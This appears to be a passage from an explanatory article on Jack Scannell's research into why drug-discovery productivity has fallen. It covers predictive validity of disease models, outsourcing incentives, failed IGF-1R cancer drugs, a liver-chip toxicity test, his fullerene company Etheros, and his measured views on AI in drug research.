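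Suppose that the next trial costs $30 million per candidate and separates good drugs from bad ones perfectly, and that a good drug is worth $300 million. With the old test, each starting candidate is worth $13.5 million, which is $24 million in expected reward minus $10.5 million in expected trial costs. The better test leaves the reward unchanged and cuts the trial costs to about $6.5 million, so the value rises to about $17.5 million. An analyst who follows the standard method, using the new pass rate but keeping the historical 23% success rate for the next trial, will get about $8.3 million and wrongly conclude that the better test lowers the value.

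Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, developed a fuller version. John Mellnik worked at Leigham Strategy in California. He and Scannell replaced "good" and "bad" with a continuous scale, since some approved drugs earn far more than others and a few earn almost nothing. Their model keeps track of the result a trial reports, the true effect on whatever the trial measures, and the drug's true capacity to succeed. They linked four stages together, so that what a company learns at one stage carries over to the next:

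| Stage | Correlation with true capacity | Share passing | Chance that a survivor earns a positive return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 0.50 | 69% | 6% |
| Phase 1 | 0.60 | 54% | 11% |
| Phase 2 | 0.65 | 34% | 24% |
| Phase 3 and approval | 0.80 | 61% | 38% |

A candidate starts with about a 5% chance of a positive return. If every correlation is zero, the same proportions pass at each stage, but the chance stays at 5% through to approval. It is therefore impossible to tell from pass rates alone whether a company is choosing well. Mellnik and Scannell chose inputs that would produce pass rates similar to the industry's. Many other combinations would do the same, so the correlations in the table are illustrations rather than estimates.

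Their work also limits the claim about small improvements. In a single-stage example that passes 39% of candidates, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance of a positive return by 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 added only 1.5%. With such a lenient threshold, a fairly good test passes nearly all the good candidates, so a better one adds little. The large gains in the 2016 paper came from much stricter selection.

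Scannell conceded to Lubroth that users may not know precisely how wrong the usual success rates are. They can still argue that the rates are too high or too low, for example because a new biomarker should make the next trial more likely to succeed.

### Why companies underinvest in models

Scannell attributes underinvestment in models partly to blind valuation methods, but he puts at least as much weight on the difficulty of keeping the benefits of better models. A company can patent a compound, but much of the value of a better model goes to its rivals. Cancer researchers told him that they knew their models were poor. But if they paid for better ones, competitors could wait for their early trial results, learn which target worked and make their own drugs against it.

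He studied this kind of leakage with two economists who use game theory, Etienne Billette de Villemeur of the University of Lille and Bruno Versaevel of EM Lyon Business School. In *One Lab, Two Firms, Many Possibilities* (2019), the economists had already modelled one research firm selling to two drug companies. In *Biopharmaceutical R&D outsourcing* (2021), the three applied that model to the drug industry's productivity.

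They argue that a supplier's bargaining power depends on how much its buyers compete for it. A contractor that runs late-stage trials may be unable to find enough patients for two rival vaccines at once, and neither rival learns much from the other's trial. Each therefore wants the contractor for itself, and the contractor can charge a good price. A firm with a new general-purpose technology is in a weaker position because it can serve many customers cheaply and each customer learns from the others' projects. Every drug company therefore has a reason to let someone else pay first. In the model, the technology firm's share of the expected profit falls to zero while it still carries some of the risk.

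As evidence, Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cited long-run share returns. A dollar invested in drug companies in 1980 had grown to $114 by the end of 2015, against $8 for a dollar in biotech. In Innogen's *The hidden cost of R&D outsourcing* (2022), Scannell suggested that trade in research may have shifted profits from biotech to the big companies and risk from the big companies to biotech. The returns fit that idea, but also several others, such as investors overpaying for exciting young firms. According to the economists' earlier work, however, the prospect of a buyout can encourage early investment. This helps less when the technology is valuable mainly because many customers can use it, since the buyer may keep it for itself.

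The economists modelled outsourced research in general, so applying their argument to disease models is an extrapolation. Nobody has measured how much less companies spend on disease models than would be best for the industry. The incentives Scannell describes are plausible, though, and other insiders recognise them. David Shaywitz, a columnist on the drug industry, endorsed his account in *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?* (2026). Scientists who admit that their models are bad may see their programmes cut, and academics rarely build careers on checking whether a particular mouse resembles a human disease.

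In 2022, Scannell and his co-authors wrote that changing patent law would be very hard. They preferred that groups of drug companies jointly pay the organisations that build and maintain models, as far as competition law allows.

### Testing the theory

The theory's most awkward problem is that validity is so hard to measure. Candidates that fail in mice almost never reach patients, so nobody finds out which of them would have worked. Only a tiny, unrepresentative sample gets both a model score and a human result, and the human result may take a decade.

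Scannell replies that companies can test whether a model correctly ranks drugs with known effects in people, at least for diseases that already have enough drugs. For other diseases, experts can estimate the correlation and give a range, such as 0.7 with limits of 0.4 and 0.8. He argues that measurement only has to reduce uncertainty and is cheap by the industry's standards. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to adapt one detailed checklist and then a week or two for each rodent model, while the research behind each candidate entering trials costs about $100 million on average.

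This is a good case for trying, especially since so little is done now. One review of 28 dossiers for drugs entering their first human trials found that fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model. But a checklist is also a kind of model, so someone has to show that high marks are associated with drugs that work. Scannell and his co-authors suggested using one set of old projects to design the marking scheme and another set, which the designers had not seen, to test it.

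The historical claim is weaker. Scannell and Bosley offered their account of good models dropping out of use only as a hypothesis. Their calculations show that a modest fall in average validity could have cancelled huge gains in laboratory efficiency, but no one has a record of validity going back to 1950 to show whether such a fall happened. The account also risks being circular, like the "low-hanging fruit" argument, because poor models can't explain the shortage of drugs if the main sign of a poor model is that few good drugs came out of it.

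Under their own equations, success rates can also fall because existing drugs have improved. If a model has a correlation of 0.5 and the top 1 in 10,000 candidates advance, about 35% of those that advance will be good when 1% of all candidates are good. If better existing drugs raise the standard until only 0.1% qualify, the figure drops to about 10%, although the model is as valid as before. This is the "better than the Beatles" problem, and it can't be distinguished from a fall in validity by success rates alone.

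Scannell relies on individual cases to support his historical account. For the antibiotics of the 1930s and 1990s, he and his co-authors calculated that the best of 200 compounds from a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million from a test with a correlation of 0.2. However, they chose both correlations to make the point.

Hepatitis C is better evidence because the model clearly came before the drugs. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so searching for drugs that attack it directly was impractical. About ten years later a team created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably in cultured cells. Companies then used them to develop several classes of drug that cure the disease. This strongly supports the idea that a missing model can block a whole field, though it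 isn't evidence about whether models got worse on average.

A company can apply the theory by choosing diseases for which good models already exist, even if the theory's account of the past remains unsettled. Scannell calls this approach "problem choice". Drug Target Review, a trade publication, reports that Vertex and Regeneron have followed it by favouring diseases with strong genetic evidence in humans. Projects with such evidence are roughly twice as likely to succeed. But rivals can read the same genetic studies, so the best-supported targets attract many competitors, which reduces the financial gain.

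## Work inside drug companies and views on artificial intelligence

Scannell has worked at two drug-discovery companies. After leaving Bernstein, he headed discovery research at the first, e-Therapeutics, an Oxford-based firm that Malcolm Young had built on his own brain-network research. Newcastle University lists the 1999 paper on the cat's brain, with Scannell as first author, among the studies behind the company.

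Scannell was probably at e-Therapeutics for some or all of the time between leaving Bernstein in July 2012 and setting up his consultancy in August 2014. BioCentury's *Network revival* (2012), published the month he left Bernstein, described e-Therapeutics as expanding from finding new uses for existing drugs into discovering its own, which would explain why it wanted a head of discovery.

### Network pharmacology at e-Therapeutics

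Network pharmacology is the search for compounds that act on several proteins in a network at once, rather than on a single target. The idea came partly from simulations in which Young and his Newcastle colleagues deleted areas and connections from a computer model of the cortex. Networks of this type can lose most of their points without much harm, because signals take another route, but a few heavily connected points are critical. If a disease depends on a similar network of proteins, a drug may need to block the right handful of them to have much effect.

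The company's scientists collected published data on which proteins interact, built a model of the network behind a disease, and searched it for the set of proteins whose loss would disrupt it most. They then looked for a compound that acted on that set, at first among existing compounds, which often have safety data. One was dexanabinol, which had failed as a treatment for brain injury and which e-Therapeutics tried against cancer. By May 2013, 17 patients had received it in two early trials, and one, with oesophageal cancer, had responded. These results were far too limited to show whether the method works, but investors liked the idea. The company raised £40 million in early 2013, and by June its market value was £92.7 million.

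Four years later its value had fallen to £22 million. *Right place, right time* (Edison Investment Research, 2017) reported that the company, which was a client of Edison, had no revenue and no licensing deal. The founding chief executive had left, and the company had cut its research programmes from 17 to six. A second version of its method, in use since 2014, focused less on finding a few crucial proteins and more on effects across the whole network, and used statistics to cope with gaps in the data. The models could contain thousands of proteins, and the scientists tested millions of compounds against them by computer. Machine learning had to predict the biological activity of about half of these compounds.

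Edison's best evidence for the method was that more than 10% of the compounds it selected had the desired effect in cell tests. This result is encouraging only if those tests had good predictive validity, a problem Scannell later worked on for years.

e-therapeutics (2020), as the company by then styled itself, was still promoting its network biology in an April statement to the stock market. According to BusinessCloud, however, it also expanded into RNA interference under new management. Drugs of this kind usually silence one chosen gene. A network model may still help to choose the gene, but the drug itself is close to the one-target approach that the company began by rejecting.

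Scannell still finds the original premise plausible. He told Lubroth that many psychiatric drugs are "magic shotguns" that bind to numerous receptors, and that the pattern of binding has no simple relationship to the effect on the patient. He suspects that drugs often work through more proteins than their official explanations mention. But it is easier to win support for a simple explanation. When a friend of his took detailed maps of biological pathways to a company's portfolio committee, the friend had to come back with a diagram of three or four boxes and a couple of arrows.

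Companies also like single targets for a practical reason. Chemists improve a compound by changing it slightly, testing it and changing it again, so they need a quick result that they can interpret. Measuring how well a compound binds to one protein gives them that. Scannell's alternative is a better test. When Brian Warrington worked with James Black on the H2 antagonists, the team did some of this testing in live animals. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but the chemists could measure stomach acid, drug levels and side effects together. Such a test can also work even if nobody knows the target.

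### Sixteen failed drugs for one target

Scannell later helped to document what can happen when many companies choose the same target. *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* (2023) examined cancer drugs aimed at the insulin-like growth factor-1 receptor (IGF-1R), a protein on the surface of cells that passes on growth signals. Blocking it looked like a way to restrain tumours. Scannell wrote the paper with Valerie Jentzsch and Leeza Osipenko, both then at the London School of Economics, and John Hickman, a co-author of his 2022 paper on predictive validity.

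They searched the US trials registry for every cancer trial of an IGF-1R drug from 2000 to July 2021. They found 16 drugs and 183 trials, with an estimated 12,396 patients. Trials of three antibodies, from Amgen, Eli Lilly and Pfizer, accounted for 62% of those patients. No regulator approved any of the 16 drugs for cancer, although one was later used to treat Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder.

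The commercial database Evaluate supplied cost estimates for 129 of the trials, which came to $1.63 billion. For the other 54, Jentzsch and colleagues multiplied the number of patients by the average cost per patient at that phase. They didn't know what academic trials cost, so they tried the full industry figure, half of it and a fifth of it. The $1.63 billion is a low estimate for the whole effort because it leaves out those 54 trials and the cost of capital.

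For the study, Jentzsch and colleagues collected 62 published results in which researchers had grafted human tumours into mice and given them one of the drugs alone. In 31 of these, the drug reduced tumour growth by less than half. Many experimenters had started treatment before the tumours were properly established, and most had not checked whether the tumours grew back afterwards. The published results probably also make the drugs look better than they are, since companies may not have published their worse results.

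So the weak results should have worried the companies, and the strong ones turned out to be misleading. This closely fits Scannell's view of bad models, but the study has no comparison group. Judging whether poor mouse results were a useful warning would require the same figures for cancer drugs that succeeded. If half of those results were also below 50%, poor mouse results would not have helped predict failure.

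The drugs may also have failed because tumours switched to a different growth signal when this one was blocked, or because the trials enrolled the wrong patients. Jentzsch and colleagues doubt the second explanation, because most of the trials reportedly used biomarkers, and one drug failed in bowel cancer even though laboratory work had identified markers for it. A review published the same year, *IGF-1R targeting in cancer*, suggests that the receptor's location within the cell may also matter.

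Jentzsch and colleagues suggest that so many companies invested in the same approach because the success of trastuzumab, an earlier breast cancer drug that also blocks a growth receptor, had raised expectations, and because managers followed one another. They estimate that the industry spends $50 billion to $60 billion a year on cancer research that is failing or will fail.

### Putting a price on a liver chip

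Scannell's work with Emulate, a Boston company, concerned a test that might be better than the existing ones. Emulate makes a small piece of clear, flexible plastic with two channels separated by a porous membrane. Human liver cells grow in one channel and three supporting types of liver cell in the other, while fluid flows past them. The test is meant to detect drugs that damage the liver before any patient takes them.

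Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, used 870 chips to test 27 drugs whose effects on people were known. The staff who dosed and analysed the chips did not know which drug was which. The researchers looked for damaged cells, a fall in the production of albumin (a protein that healthy liver cells make) and leakage of an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver injury. They then divided the lowest harmful dose by the concentration found in patients, and counted the drug as toxic if the ratio was below a threshold.

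| Test | Threshold | Toxic drugs detected | Safe drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, cells from two donors | Similar to one in earlier research | 12 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Chip, two donors, adjusted for protein binding | Chosen from these results | 13 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Chip, first donor only, adjusted | Chosen from these results | 17 of 22 | 5 of 5 |
| Clumps of liver cells (spheroids), adjusted | Chosen from existing results | 9 of 19 | 3 of 3 |

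The adjustment makes sense because only drug molecules that are not stuck to proteins can act on cells. But the 87% sensitivity is 13 out of 15, and Ewart and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result. The 100% figure for safe drugs is based on three drugs, so the chip's true rate of clearing safe drugs could be as low as about 30%.

Emulate sells the chip and its employees were among the authors, so it had an interest in a good result. Scannell listed his consultancy as his affiliation. The study had some protections against bias besides the blinding: a consortium of drug companies had recommended most of the drugs, and two outside toxicologists checked the data. But the team also added eight drugs on which spheroids were already known to perform badly, which favours the chip in the comparison.

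The economic half of the paper uses Scannell's method of valuing decisions. Its model divides drug candidates into four groups, by whether they are safe and whether they are effective, and follows each group through the trials. Liver damage causes about 13% of trial failures due to safety. If the chip catches 87% of those, about 11.3% fewer toxic drugs enter trials, which in the model raises the value of a company's portfolio by 2.8%. Small-molecule drugs account for 56% of the world's roughly $196 billion of R&D spending. Ewart and colleagues applied the 2.8% to that share and estimated a gain of about $3 billion a year.

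The last step is the weakest, because a 2.8% rise in the value of a portfolio is not the same as 2.8% of the company's research spending. The paper also gives a figure of $24 billion a year for five organ chips, which assumes that the other four would be as sensitive as this one. The dollar figures are more like a sales argument than a measurement, but the model does show how a buyer could work out what a better test is worth.

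### Why Scannell co-founded Etheros

Scannell told Lubroth that before 2022 he would almost certainly have ruled out working on age-related brain disease, where the animal models are notoriously poor. He changed his mind because of Marc Feldmann, an immunologist who pioneered the anti-TNF drugs for rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. Feldmann had come across a set of compounds that reminded him of anti-TNF, and introduced Scannell to Laura Dugan, the neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University who had created them. The three founded Etheros with the chemist Subhasish Chakraborty.

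The compounds are fullerenes, hollow balls of (usually) 60 carbon atoms, with chemical groups attached that make them soluble in water. They remove superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen that the body produces during respiration and inflammation and that can damage cells. The reaction is:

2 O₂⁻ + 2 H⁺ → O₂ + H₂O₂

Scannell told Kohler (2025), in *Small Molecule Enzyme Mimetics In Age-Related Neurodegeneration*, why he expects this to succeed where other antioxidants have disappointed. An ordinary antioxidant molecule is often used up after one reaction, while a catalyst survives and can repeat the reaction thousands of times a second. Ali, Hardt and colleagues (2004), in *A biologically effective fullerene (C60) derivative with superoxide dismutase mimetic properties*, found that the lead compound, C3, works about 100 times more slowly than the superoxide dismutases, the body's own enzymes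 for this job.

The range of the evidence persuaded Scannell. Over 25 years, Dugan had obtained positive results in 12 double-blind, placebo-controlled studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. The conditions studied included chemically induced parkinsonism, crushed spinal cords, an inherited form of motor neurone disease and ordinary ageing.

The size of the benefit varies a lot. In the macaques, treatment began a week after the brain injury, and two months later the treated animals moved better and had more dopamine in the affected region. In a funding pitch to VitaDAO, a collective that finances research on ageing, Etheros said the compound delayed death by eight days in mice with the inherited disease, which die at about four months. Etheros also reported an 11% increase in the median lifespan of normal mice. Scannell gave Kohler a figure of about 14%, apparently for the same experiment,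 and did not explain the difference.

### Can bad models add up to good evidence?

Scannell accepts that models of brain disease are usually wrong, but he argues that Dugan's models are each wrong for different reasons, which he jokingly calls "uncorrelated wrongness". If a drug works in all of them, the flaws of any one model can't easily explain its success.

The statistics behind this are simple. Suppose that *n* studies each estimate the same effect, with an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *c*. The error variance of their average is:

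σ² × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n

With 12 studies whose errors are unrelated, the variance falls to 1/12 of its original size, or about 0.08. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.54, which is higher than the variance from two independent studies. Adding more studies barely helps, because even a hundred would leave it at 0.505.

So nearly everything depends on how far the studies share the same flaws, and there are good reasons to think they share some. The studies come from one scientist's research programme and concern closely related compounds. All the animals differ from human patients, whose brain diseases can develop over decades. Superoxide may matter more in the animals' injuries than in human disease. Nearly all the animal studies of the stroke drug tirilazad involved very early treatment, which shows how a shared flaw can remain however many studies give positive results.

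Selective reporting is another worry. Blinding stops experimenters from favouring the treated animals, but negative studies can still go unpublished. Selective reporting probably doesn't explain all the positive results. If the compounds did nothing and each study had a 5% chance of a false positive, Dugan would have needed about 240 studies to get 12 positive ones. But if researchers could choose among several outcomes after seeing the data, that chance might be 30%, and 40 studies would be enough. There is also a subtler kind of selection, because Feldmann noticed this research for its striking results, and among thousands of laboratories a few will have such results partly by luck.

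Outside reviewers liked the science but saw other risks. VitaDAO's *VDP-74 [Assessment]: Etheros Pharma* records their concerns in March 2023 that many untargeted antioxidants had failed, that Etheros had no current patent, and that safety would be hard to prove because no fullerene drug had reached human trials. The reviewers gave the project an average score of 3.9 out of 5, and VitaDAO's members voted overwhelmingly in favour. Etheros had sought $250,000 from VitaDAO, whose project page, *Etheros*, gives the funding as $50,000.

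Human data would be more useful than any further argument about the animal results, but there was no public sign of such data by late 2026. In December 2025, when a Singapore longevity fund invested in Etheros, Pharmaceutical Technology's *Immortal Dragons Will Help Etheros Target Aging and Related Diseases* (2025) reported that the company still had to complete the safety studies regulators require and scale up manufacturing. Scannell plans to start with rare, serious brain diseases, where a trial can give an answer quickly and fairly cheaply.

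As co-founder and chief executive, Scannell benefits if investors accept his argument, and most of the public account of the evidence comes from him or his company. His expertise in judging models makes his opinion worth hearing, but he isn't neutral about these models. Outside experts could score them with the checklist he and his colleagues proposed in 2022.

### Artificial intelligence

Scannell's views on AI follow from his views on models. In his 2023 OECD essay, he expected AI to help with drug research, especially the chemistry, but to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. Software that learns patterns needs many examples that resemble the real problem. He wrote of the diseases that companies still want to treat, "By AI standards, the data are lousy." Better data would take time and money. He also pointed out that biologists had used computers for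 decades while productivity was falling.

By 2026 Scannell was calling many AI tools "incredibly useful", but he still asked why they would raise overall productivity when cheap DNA sequencing had not. He told Lubroth that some of the first AI-driven drug companies had chosen laboratory tests because they produced data easily, whether or not the tests resembled human disease. He said that feeding AI such data "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second."

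Scannell much prefers companies that begin with realistic biology and use AI to get more out of it. His examples include Noetik, which he believes starts from human data, and Axiom, which predicts toxicity. He also praised Orakl Oncology, Valid Therapeutics and Biotx.ai, and disclosed that he advises all three.

Scannell calls the wilder forecasts about AI "preposterous", and his doubts concern institutions as much as data. He borrows a distinction between technoscientific and sociotechnical problems from Fred Steward, an innovation scholar who was already writing about the slowdown in new drugs in 1980. Enough engineers and money will solve a technoscientific problem, such as the Apollo moon landings. A sociotechnical problem requires technology, markets, regulation and working habits to change together, as they did when refrigeration transformed the food supply. Scannell considers AI in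 drug research mostly a sociotechnical problem.

He illustrates this with an analogy from David Shaywitz. American factories adopted electricity quickly, but at first they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around smaller motors. The analogy is a good reason to expect a delay, though it doesn't show how long it will be.

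In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argued that such a system would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things, and could then create the better data and disease models that Scannell says are missing. Amodei also argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so drugs with big effects would get through them faster.

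Companies are now making a version of this claim commercially. In *Flagship blends three biotech startups to form Etcelera*, published in October, Wu (2026) reported the merger of Etiome, Cellarity and Empress Therapeutics into an AI-aided drugmaker that claims to predict better how new medicines will fare in people. This is a claim to higher predictive validity, which the company's success rate in trials will test.

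Earlier clinical results are mixed. A 2024 review, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of such drugs had passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average. One would expect this pattern from Scannell's 2023 essay, with AI improving the chemistry more than the choice of biology. However, only ten drugs had Phase 2 results, so the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

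A more promising result came in 2025 from Insilico Medicine, which Edison had listed among e-Therapeutics' closest peers eight years earlier. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Each group had about 18 patients, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial, but it is direct evidence that AI can find a workable target in a common kind of difficult disease.

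These drugs also came from older software, because a compound takes years to reach patients, so their results are weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026. Larger Phase 2 trials of newer drugs would test Scannell's claim that poor biological data hold AI back. His sociotechnical claim, that the industry will take decades to reorganise around AI-designed drugs, is harder to test. It could be true even if such drugs start to succeed more often, and the number of approvals per billion dollars will be a slow measure of whether he is right.
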